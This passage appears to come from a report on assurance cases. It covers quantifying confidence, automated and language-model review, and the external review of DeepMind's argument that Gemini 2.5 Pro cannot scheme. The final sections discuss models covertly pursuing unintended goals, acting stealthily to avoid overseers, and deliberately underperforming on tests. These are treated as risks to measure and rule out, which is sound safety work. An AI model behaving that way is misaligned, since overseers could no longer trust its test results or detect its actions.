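The figures in that example come from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows a dependency. The assessor supplies a table of probabilities for each node, and software calculates the rest. In the testing example, a wrong specification makes it more likely both that the program is wrong and that the testers misjudge the results, so a pass is less convincing.

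A network could represent the dependency that the shuttle's author missed, with arrows from a node for "small child crouching" to both detector failure and radar failure. But somebody has to think of that node first. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can't derive such a network from an assurance argument, because the argument doesn't show these dependencies.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign a belief of 0.7 to a claim, 0.1 to its opposite and 0.2 to "don't know". The claim's plausibility is then 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. Audun Jøsang's opinion triangle expresses the same judgement as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The assessor can therefore distinguish a claim that nobody has tested from one with strong evidence on both sides, even though ordinary probability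 might give both 50%.

Ayoub and colleagues use this theory to combine two independent items of evidence. In their example, a fault tree gives a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and a test gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. They add up the combinations in which at least one item supports the claim and neither opposes it:

```
(0.7 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.66
```

They then divide by 0.81, because in the other 0.19 the two items contradict each other. The combined belief is about 0.815, higher than the belief from either item alone.

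### Twelve proposals and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such proposals for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. (Graydon had also helped to develop the separate confidence argument.)

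For each proposal, they looked at its claims and the evidence given for them. They then tried to reproduce its worked example and changed the inputs to see whether the result was still believable. They kept the original rules and weights where possible, to avoid being accused of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

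One counterexample concerns the method of Ayoub and colleagues. A system has 21 hazards, and the claim that each one is under control has equal weight. Belief is 0.8 for twenty of the claims and 0.815 for the other, so the average is 0.801. Then it turns out that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. Graydon and Holloway reduce the belief for that hazard to 0.05:

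```
(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
```

The result has hardly changed, and the argument still passes the test that Ayoub and colleagues seem to apply, that uncertainty should be low compared with belief. But the claim that hazard 20 is under control has almost no support, and one uncontrolled hazard can kill somebody.

The other counterexample uses a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, in which there is a 90% chance that the two known hazards have been eliminated. The network also includes confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

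| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Nobody who was almost sure the list was incomplete would be 86% confident in the system. The odd result comes from one of the probability tables, which gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called those figures "very arbitrary".

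Little evidence supported the proposals, and only two came with an empirical study. In one, 31 students assessed short arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements by about one category on the rating scale. But the researchers had used the same data to set up the method. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but they had seen only a presentation of it.

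Graydon and Holloway conclude that methods for calculating confidence need more validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They accept that a method which fails in unusual cases might still do better than unaided judgement, but showing this would take experiments or historical studies. For example, researchers could test whether different analysts get similar results, or whether systems with low confidence scores have more accidents.

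### Why simple multiplication fails

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method had two rules. The product rule assumes the subclaims are independent and multiplies the confidence in each. The sum of doubts adds up the doubt in each subclaim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. It doesn't assume independence, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false can't be more than the sum of the separate chances.

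With twenty subclaims at 0.99 each, the rules give:

```
Product:         0.99^20       = 0.82
Sum of doubts:   1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80
```

The results are the same whether the twenty subclaims are in one group or four groups of five, and whether they concern twenty different dangers or support the same claim in twenty ways. With 100 subclaims, multiplying the confidences gives 0.37, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0. A developer who replaces one vague claim with ten careful ones will usually get a lower score.

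The arithmetic is correct, but it estimates the chance that every subclaim is true, and the top claim may be true even if one of them is false. For example, the shuttle could injure slightly too many passengers and still meet its overall limit because it injures hardly anyone else. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use.

### Formulas for different kinds of step

In their new method, from December 2025, the formula depends on why a step has several subclaims. In the table, c1, c2 and c3 are the confidence in three subclaims, and d1, d2 and d3 are the corresponding doubts. The results are for confidence values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

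| How the subclaims are related | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they support the same claim in independent ways | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | 0.997 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the claim | Weighted average, here with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | The highest of c1, c2 and c3 | 0.9 |
| Cumulative: each depends on those before it | c1 × (c2 if the first is true) × (c3 if the first two are true), here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |

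For the same three subclaims, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.612 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0.55. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the evidence, and the diagram may not show which formula applies. Herd and colleagues (2026) address the same ambiguity in GSN. They work towards a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of the parts determines the meaning of the whole, as a basis for calculating confidence.

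In every case, the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim. Suppose the shuttle's developer has two lines of evidence about how radar-triggered braking performs when the detector has failed. Track tests give 95% confidence and a simulation gives 80%. The diverse formula gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.20, or 99%. The assessor is 90% confident in the side claim that the tests and the simulation don't share an error, so the final result is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%.

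That is lower than the 95% from the track tests alone, so adding good evidence has reduced confidence. The multiplication treats the whole argument as worthless if the side claim is false, but the track tests would still be worth 95% even if the simulation added nothing. A better calculation includes both possibilities:

```
(0.90 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 0.986
```

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which confidences of 95% and 90% combine to 89.5% once confidence in the side claim is included. They say that diversity adds little when confidence in the side claim is low, but here it reduces confidence, because 89.5% is lower than both starting figures.

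The partitioned formula can err in the other direction. Here it is for the four groups of people in G1, with invented weights for each group's share of the concern:

| Group | Weight | Confidence | Weight × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing ahead | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Behind parked cars | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| At stops | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.050 |
| Passengers | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.90 |

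The chance that all four subclaims are true can't be more than 80%, the confidence in the weakest one, yet the formula gives 90%. A weighted average is a correct probability when exactly one of the parts will apply, as when a journey is made in either wet or dry weather. G1 covers all four groups at once, and the argument for it needs every subclaim. The 90% is better understood as the share of the original concern that the evidence has removed, and the university could easily mistake it for the chance that G1 is true.

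### Does the reply meet the counterexamples?

The new method deals well with the incomplete hazard list. Completeness is a side claim, so the assessor multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in completeness. If confidence in the other claims is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and less than 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method deals less well with the failed proof for one hazard out of 21. They concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But they argue that in Assurance 2.0, confidence is calculated only after the argument has been judged sound. No assessor would accept a subclaim with 5% confidence as true, so the review would stop before any calculation.

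This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the earlier check rather than the calculation to catch the fault. It also helps less when a subclaim is doubtful but not hopeless. If twenty subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 70%, an assessor might let the argument through, and the average would be almost 98%. The product rule gives 57%, which is at least low enough to prompt a closer look. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the old rules for this kind of warning, though anyone can find the weak subclaim by reading the list of inputs.

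Graydon and Holloway also object that results can depend on how the safety case's author divides the hazards. The plain average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system is the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this objection contrived and reply that if someone splits a test campaign into ten, each part will deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of splitting evidence, but the objection is about splitting claims. One hazard is at least as likely to be under control as all ten are, so confidence in each smaller claim should stay the same or rise. A better answer is to divide the old claim's weight among the ten new subclaims, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

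Another complaint is that few of the twelve proposals explained how to use the result in a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a formula for this:

```
Overall risk = (confidence × risk if the argument is right)
             + (doubt × risk if the argument is wrong)
```

Suppose the university has 95% confidence in an argument that the shuttle will cause 0.8 serious injuries per 10 million kilometres. If the argument is wrong, the figure might be 5, as it could have been with the multiplication error. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.01, just over the limit. The developer might do better to reduce the harm a mistake would cause, for example by lowering the speed, than to try to raise confidence by another percentage point.

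The main criticism remains unanswered. Graydon and Holloway asked for evidence that real assessors get trustworthy results, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples and mathematical reasoning, not a trial. They claim less for their method than some earlier authors did, recommending it as a supplement for comparing arguments and deciding where to put effort, especially when a less dangerous system needs less assurance.

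### A trial on a frontier AI argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the two older rules to a small part of the argument that an AI model can't help with cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the model goes offline within one more day.

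The researchers made up probabilities for the evidence and side claims, which gave 48%, 81% and 56% for the three subclaims. With 80% for the side claim that there is no delay between the stages, confidence in this fragment is 17% by the product rule and 0 by the sum of doubts. Each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3% to reach 95% by either rule. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures about future events, and a full safety case would have many more inputs.

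The new formulas don't help here. Bloomfield and Rushby class the step as cumulative because each stage depends on the one before. The correct calculation is again a product, which they put at about 22% because they leave out the side claim. The result is low because the plan needs every stage to work.

The trial also tested whether language models could supply the probabilities. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of experts, it used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They went through up to five rounds and stopped early if their estimates were close enough.

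The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by answering 40% every time.

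The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber argument was justified. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the possibility that models scheme to get around the training meant to bring out their abilities. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

A method can be consistent without being accurate. Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model also miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people with different training. A newer model would probably forecast better, but this would be hard to check because people may never learn whether a particular defeater was justified.

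The numbers were more useful for deciding what to investigate first. One defeater was that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting the first would raise the product from 17% to 25%, and refuting the second only to 20%. The researchers combined this effect with the chance that each defeater was justified and the work needed to investigate it, and ranked the detection defeater first. The inputs were guesses, but a rough ranking can still be right when errors in them are large enough to make the 17% meaningless.

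### What practitioners rely on

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. All 19 used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Five described a stricter kind of review in which someone checks whether the premises of each argument step support its conclusion.

Participants preferred qualitative methods and were wary of numerical ones. Their reasons for not using confidence methods in general included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. One participant's organisation had produced several safety cases before it first looked for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about half of which were hard to fix. The engineers could not have identified those problems from a percentage for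 the top claim.

But the popularity of review doesn't show that it measures confidence better than calculation does. One participant thought people trusted peer review too much, and the two reviewers who looked for fallacies in three public safety cases mostly found different ones. Review needs validation too, by the standard that Graydon and Holloway apply to calculations. Its advantage is that an unconvinced reviewer can say which step is weak and why, so the developer knows what to repair.

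If the university still wants a number for G1, the assessor should give a range, list the inputs, and show which of them would change the decision if they were wrong.

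## Which checks can software and language models do?

Careful review takes skilled people a long time, and two reviewers of the same safety case often find different faults, so developers would like software to do part of the work. Whether software can do a check depends mostly on how much of the argument's meaning the check requires. A program can find an unconnected arrow without interpreting the text in the boxes, but detecting that the argument omits a group of pedestrians requires understanding that text.

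### Rules about boxes and arrows

The simplest checks treat a GSN diagram as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and ignore the words. Software can compare every arrow with the notation's list of legal links, so it would reject a test report placed directly under a strategy. Two other rules can be stated exactly, using n → m to mean that a "supported by" arrow runs from n to m.

```
No cycles:             no chain of arrows n1 → n2 → ... → nk
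                       returns to its starting point (nk = n1)

No unsupported goals:  for every goal or strategy n, there is
                       some element m with n → m
```

Neither rule is enough alone. A goal with nothing beneath it satisfies the first, and two goals that support only each other satisfy the second. The two rules and the rule about legal links together guarantee that anyone who follows the arrows down from a goal eventually reaches a solution, because the diagram is finite and the path can't go round in a circle or stop at a goal or strategy. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, likewise require every path to end in evidence. They point out that such checks don't cover what is written in each element, so a solution that names an irrelevant report would pass.

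Some tools use stricter rules. Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues' *Checkable Safety Cases* adopts a formal definition by Denney and Pai under which a goal can't point directly to another goal. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* notes that GSN explicitly allows such links. But the stricter rule would have helped with the shuttle, because software would have flagged the missing strategy between G3 and the two goals about braking. An author in a hurry could still have passed the check by writing "Argument over braking systems".

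### Comparing the argument with the system

The next group of checks compares the argument with other engineering records. Cârlan and colleagues give some GSN elements a fixed meaning and link them to entries in the developer's models of hazards, requirements and design. For example, a strategy that argues over all hazards links to the hazard list, and each goal beneath it links to one hazard. If an engineer adds a hazard, the software warns that no goal covers it, and if an engineer deletes one, it reports a broken link.

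The example is a system that drives a car through city intersections. Software can also check whether evidence is out of date, or whether one requirement supports another in the argument but not in the requirements model. These checks don't cover claims written as free text, so software can usually check only part of a safety case.

A check of this kind could have caught the shuttle's outdated speed log if the log had included a field for the release number and somebody had filled it in correctly. It couldn't have detected that the passengers were missing, because a hazard list and an argument that both leave them out are consistent with each other.

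### Testing whether a conclusion follows

To test the reasoning itself, software needs the claims in a form it can process. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to provide this for Assurance 2.0. Whoever writes the safety case records an object, a property and an environment alongside the text of each claim. For G5 these might be the radar brake, its failure rate and the ring road. A plug-in then turns evidence into facts, argument steps into rules and the top claim into a question. The solver s(CASP) works backwards from the question through the rules to check whether the facts support the claim.

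If they don't, the user can ask the opposite question and get an explanation, such as an unanswered defeater. The user can also add rules about the subject. One rule might forbid a case from claiming both that a program has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks. Another might require certain properties to appear together. Murugesan and colleagues tried this on ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. One of their rules required every assessment to have a completed process, and the solver identified the security assessment as the one without it.

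The translation turns each argument step into a rule, so the solver doesn't check whether the step is sound. If someone enters "G3 holds if G4 and G5 hold" for the shuttle, the solver will conclude that G3 holds whenever G4 and G5 do, even if they aren't enough to support it.

It would do better if the author entered the numbers instead. Suppose the author gives a solver that can do arithmetic only the facts that there are fewer than 2.5 million crossings, that detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them, and that radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the author then checks whether there must be fewer than 0.25 collisions, the solver could return a counterexample in which both systems fail in the same 249 crossings. The author would then see that the argument needs a claim about how the failures are related.

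Yuan and colleagues propose using software to search safety cases for suspicious patterns. If a case argues that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe, the software flags that step unless the case includes a statement about how the parts interact. The software can't check whether the statement is true, so an author could avoid the warning by writing that there are no interactions.

Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, formalised the central part of GSN and worked out what must be true for an argument to be internally consistent. From this they derived questions that a reviewer can ask about an ordinary argument in English, so safety case authors don't have to write any logic.

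### Is formalisation worth the trouble?

Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising assurance or similar arguments, and found no substantial evidence of benefit in any of them. Eleven proposed putting some of an argument's content into symbolic logic, but only one of these offered evidence that the errors logic can catch are common, citing Greenwell and colleagues' review of three public safety cases. Graydon examined the 45 fallacies found in that review and concluded that none was strictly formal, meaning visible from the form of the argument alone.

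A proof checker would accept this invented argument: Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, so Desert Bank is next to a river. The argument is formally valid, but it uses "bank" in two senses. A checker would also accept a rule that a program meets its deadlines if someone has reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed, although neither the review nor the tests show how fast the program runs.

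Formalisation can also make a safety case harder to understand, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use safety cases never learned symbolic logic. If they misunderstand the argument, they may make more mistakes than the checker prevents. Graydon suggests testing this by giving people from these backgrounds formal and informal versions of the same argument and comparing their speed and comprehension.

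Rushby makes the main reply, which Graydon reports fairly. Rushby would formalise only the parts suited to formalisation, so that experts can spend their time on the rest. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, which suggests that people do miss such errors. An assessor could also remove an assumption and see which conclusions fail. But Rushby agreed that the benefit was a hypothesis and called for experiments.

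Murugesan and colleagues, who include Rushby, address the worry about readers by keeping the English text and adding only the three short fields. Their extra rules can also catch more than formal fallacies, because a rule that lists the evidence a claim needs can reveal that some is missing. But somebody has to write the rule first, and the benefit is greatest when the developer can reuse it for many releases. They report positive feedback from authors and evaluators in avionics and nuclear power, but not how many faults the method found or how long it took.

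Graydon's criticism is therefore still a good reason not to formalise a whole safety case, but it is a weaker objection to formalising only a few numerical steps. The shuttle safety case has two errors in such steps, and a solver could have found both.

### Language models that look for doubts

Language models can read ordinary English, so nobody has to translate the argument. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst and find defeaters for one claim at a time. They used two assurance cases. The first, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 known defeaters. The second, a fragment about a drone's battery, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The model received no other information about either system.

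Two researchers compared the model's answers with the defeaters that analysts had written. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible problems with the drone that the analysts had left out, including attacks by birds.

The 17 misses show that the model had trouble with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider was that the system monitors for the loss of a particular signal. An analyst had asked whether another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it, but none of the model's defeaters concerned the choice of signal. The worst error in the shuttle case was also an unstated assumption, that the two braking systems fail independently.

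Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 such works for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Eight of the works tested their methods, and Graydon and Lehman found all the tests inadequate. Some asked a model questions about notation, which is a poor test because the answers are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written, as *CoDefeater* did. The models may have seen those examples in training, and most of the examples were small academic ones that lack much of what a real certification needs. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments.

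Memory probably doesn't explain the result for the drone, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written that case. But matching a human list is also a weak test because it gives no credit for a good doubt that the analysts missed and no penalty for a bad one. Gohar and Lutz mention that some suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, such as a defeater about budgets. An engineer who has to read fifty such suggestions to find one good doubt may stop reading carefully.

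### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* tests models on the whole review. The researchers turned published GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing into structured prose, then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review each case against the four argument-review stages in the GSN standard. Each model had to list problems, explain them, suggest repairs and give a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed). Some prompts also set out the steps to follow, and some included an example of a human review.

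The researchers judged the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The three measures show whether a review would help its reader, but not what share of the real faults it found. To measure that, researchers could plant known faults in a case, like the two in the shuttle's branch about bus stops, and count the faults a model misses and the false alarms it raises.

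Software could also grade the doubts, or defeaters, that a model suggests. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner's *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for a car's cruise control and the collider's protection system. Two reviewers had rated each defeater's account of what was wrong, where and why, with each part scored from 0 (missing or unusable) to 2 (specific and reasonable). They often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as would be expected by chance.

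Rohlinger and colleagues trained simple classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers agreed about, then tested them on defeaters that the reviewers disagreed about. They report an average F1 score of 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.) But a rating appears to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer. When compared with one reviewer at a time, the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

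The classifier also gave the top rating to over 90% of what it graded. The published counts imply that a program that always answered "2" would have matched at least one reviewer more than 90% of the time. Rohlinger and colleagues report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but this was easy to achieve because the test set was chosen for the reviewers' disagreements. The study is stronger evidence that experts need a clearer standard for a good defeater than it is that software can apply such a standard.

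In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried a different kind of program, a graph neural network that learns from both the text and the arrows. They collected 46 assurance cases written by people and 217 generated by GPT-4o. One task was to decide whether an arrow should connect two elements.

| Training data | Chance of ranking a real link above a false one |
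|---|---|
| Human cases | 86% |
| Generated cases only | 67% |
| Both | 87% |

These results are for the best network, tested on human cases. Guessing would score 50%, and three small language models given only the text scored between 51% and 59%. The false links joined elements at random, so detecting them shows only that a program can match a braking test to a braking claim, not that it can judge whether the test is good enough.

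The other task was to tell human cases from generated ones. The best networks got 97% right, but always answering "generated" would have scored 85%, because 61 of the 72 test cases were generated. The networks may also have learned quirks of this dataset rather than general differences between human and generated cases. Most of the human cases came from a single drone project with its own format, and the researchers had used GPT-4o to add the arrows to the generated cases.

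Newer models have surpassed all the language models in these studies. A current model would probably miss fewer doubts than GPT-3.5 did and write less generic reviews than GPT-4o, so the scores are a poor guide to the results a developer could get today. A better model would not solve the problems with how the studies defined a correct answer.

### Dividing the work

The shuttle's faults give a rough idea of what a developer can hand over.

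| Fault in the shuttle's case | Check that could find it | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal has no support | Rule about arrows | Decide whether the case is a draft |
| The speed log covers the wrong release | Comparison with release records | Make sure the records are right |
| Four injury limits add up to too much | Solver | Confirm that the formula means what the text says |
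| The author multiplied two failure rates | Solver, if it has the numbers | Find out how the failures are related |
| A context box contains a claim | Language model | Confirm it and ask for evidence |
| The argument leaves out passengers | Language model, perhaps | Search for other omissions |
| Testers threw out runs in which the detector failed | Language model with access to the raw records, perhaps | Question the testers |

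Software can do the first two checks almost completely, and should repeat them after every change. A solver is also more reliable than a tired reviewer once somebody has checked the translation. A language model is useful as an additional reviewer because its suggestions take little effort to get. But even when it finds no faults, a human should still search for them until someone has measured how often the model misses serious faults in that kind of safety case. The people accountable for the remaining risk should decide whether to accept it, however good the software becomes.

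### When a model has also written the case

A language model can now write a complete assurance case. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026), a model searched a company's documents and wrote 70 short cases about the security of a wildfire monitor. Of the 356 items of evidence it cited, 49 had no link to any document. Software can easily find these items, which may show where the company lacks evidence. The other 307 items referred to only 42 different sources. These references show where the evidence came from but don't establish that it is correct.

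The researchers also built an automatic evaluator to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements. They had trained the evaluator on cases from the same generator, so it may have learned to accept patterns typical of that generator, including flawed ones.

The same danger arises when a model reviews its own work or that of a similar model. If it left passengers out of the argument, it may also overlook them in the review. A model can also run the structural checks and revise the case until it passes them all. A tidy diagram is then even weaker evidence of how much thought went into the case.

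Writing a safety case can also help the people who write it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle. The shuttle's engineers might only discover that nobody has tested the radar on crouching children when they try to write the side claim. If a model writes a plausible side claim for them, they may never ask whether anyone has done that test.

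Graydon and Lehman argue that most of the effort in a safety case goes into thinking rather than typing, and people still have to do that thinking. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well people supervise models. They suggest comparing model-written arguments with a simpler alternative, in which people write the case using patterns and checklists.

If the shuttle's developer uses a model, the engineers should first write the top claim, the list of hazards and the side claims for the most dangerous steps. The model can then draft the rest and look for gaps in the engineers' work. The developer should tell the university which parts the model wrote, so that the assessor knows in which parts to open every cited report. Deciding beforehand what evidence the claims need matters even more for those parts, because a fluent argument can make an omission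 harder to notice.

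## What did structured review find in safety cases for frontier AI?

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. As outside reviewers, they used Assurance 2.0 to critique in detail Google DeepMind's argument that its large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals that its developer did not intend.

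### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind published the case in 2025. Like the cyber template, it is an inability argument. DeepMind claims that the model couldn't do severe harm even if its goals were bad. It doesn't claim that the goals are good, which would be much harder to establish.

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of the model's own circumstances, such as the fact that it is a language model and how people are using it, along with the ability to use that knowledge and seek more. Here is the argument in simplified form:

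```
Top claim  Model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm,
           even if misaligned

   Claim 1  To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need
            both top human-level stealth and basic situational
            awareness

   Claim 2  The model lacks at least one of these abilities

      EITHER  It lacks top human-level stealth
              - The test tasks reflect the stealth that real
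                scheming requires
              - The model does worse on them than people do

      OR      It lacks basic situational awareness
              - A model that fails the test tasks lacks it
              - The model fails them
```

If both claims are true, the top claim follows. DeepMind supports Claim 1 partly by comparing the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled person to commit sabotage. To support Claim 2, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

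Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind's clear presentation, its thoughtful tests and its decision to let anyone use them. They found DeepMind more open about the structure of its argument, and about some of the reasons to doubt it, than developers usually are when they publicly justify deploying frontier models.

### How the team worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI governance and testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the team was not neutral about the method.

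The reviewers first studied the method. Each then read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid influencing the others. Next they examined the case's purpose and scope and checked its structure and logic. Two reviewers took one branch each and then criticised each other's work. The team also drew a model of the system, considered how it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they built three counter-cases to argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, without claiming that severe harm would happen.

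### Faults in the structure

The top claim was broader than the argument. DeepMind's text is about harm from scheming, but the top claim also covers harm that a misaligned model doesn't try to hide. The claim is also stronger in the diagram, where the model "could not" cause severe harm, than in the abstract, where it is "almost certainly incapable" of it. DeepMind left the placeholders "X" and "Y" in the claim, although its evidence concerns particular models. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broad wording because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, the argument has to show that the oversight works. The reviewers proposed either limiting the claim to scheming in a stated deployment or adding arguments about other kinds of harm.

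Several important terms had no precise definition, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". In another paper, DeepMind had said that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a threshold, so they set their own at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They asked for definitions, with side claims to fix the scope of each term.

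The reviewers also objected to the either-or step in Claim 2. Guidance on CAE discourages such steps because an author often needs both subclaims to justify enough confidence. The reviewers added that a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm, and proposed requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

That second objection is really about Claim 1. If severe harm did require both abilities, it would be enough for the model to lack one. An author who accepts the objection should therefore change Claim 1 as well, to say that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities. The new argument is harder to support. Suppose the author is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that these judgements are independent:

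```
It lacks at least one:   1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99
It lacks both:           0.9 × 0.9     = 0.81
```

Even the 99% would be too high, because the judgements are probably not independent. For example, if the model deliberately did badly on tests, both sets of results would be misleading.

The case also had no side claims. The reviewers asked for them to justify each step, for example by arguing that the subclaims cover everything relevant. DeepMind had mentioned among its own doubts that some other ability could make top human-level stealth unnecessary, but nothing in the argument ruled this out, as a side claim might have.

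DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims without explaining how the evidence supported them. For instance, it cited its tests as evidence that the tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. A test can't establish its own relevance, so the safety case also needs an explanation of what the tasks have in common with real deployments. The proposed repair was to add an argument between each claim and its evidence. For the comparison with people, an argument is needed to show that the results were reliable enough, given that DeepMind called its human results few and noisy.

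DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 published defeaters itself. It considered these doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers suggested specific repairs for many of the defeaters, such as a wider range of tests or evidence of how well human reviewers perform. For any that remained, they wanted DeepMind to assess the risk and justify accepting it. DeepMind deserves some credit for disclosing its doubts, because a developer that didn't would have had fewer open defeaters listed.

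Finally, DeepMind did not describe the system's parts and how they interact. It mostly treated the system as a language model with people overseeing it from outside. In practice, the system may also include tools, a memory, access permissions and automatic monitors. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had mainly tested one, the language model. They proposed testing the whole system as deployed, or limiting the claim to the part DeepMind had tested.

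The lack of a system model also made it hard to say when the case would expire. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. But the argument relies on the model lacking abilities such as situational awareness and planning, which developers will be trying to improve because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions that would invalidate the case, such as a model update or a jump in test scores.

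### What the evidence supported

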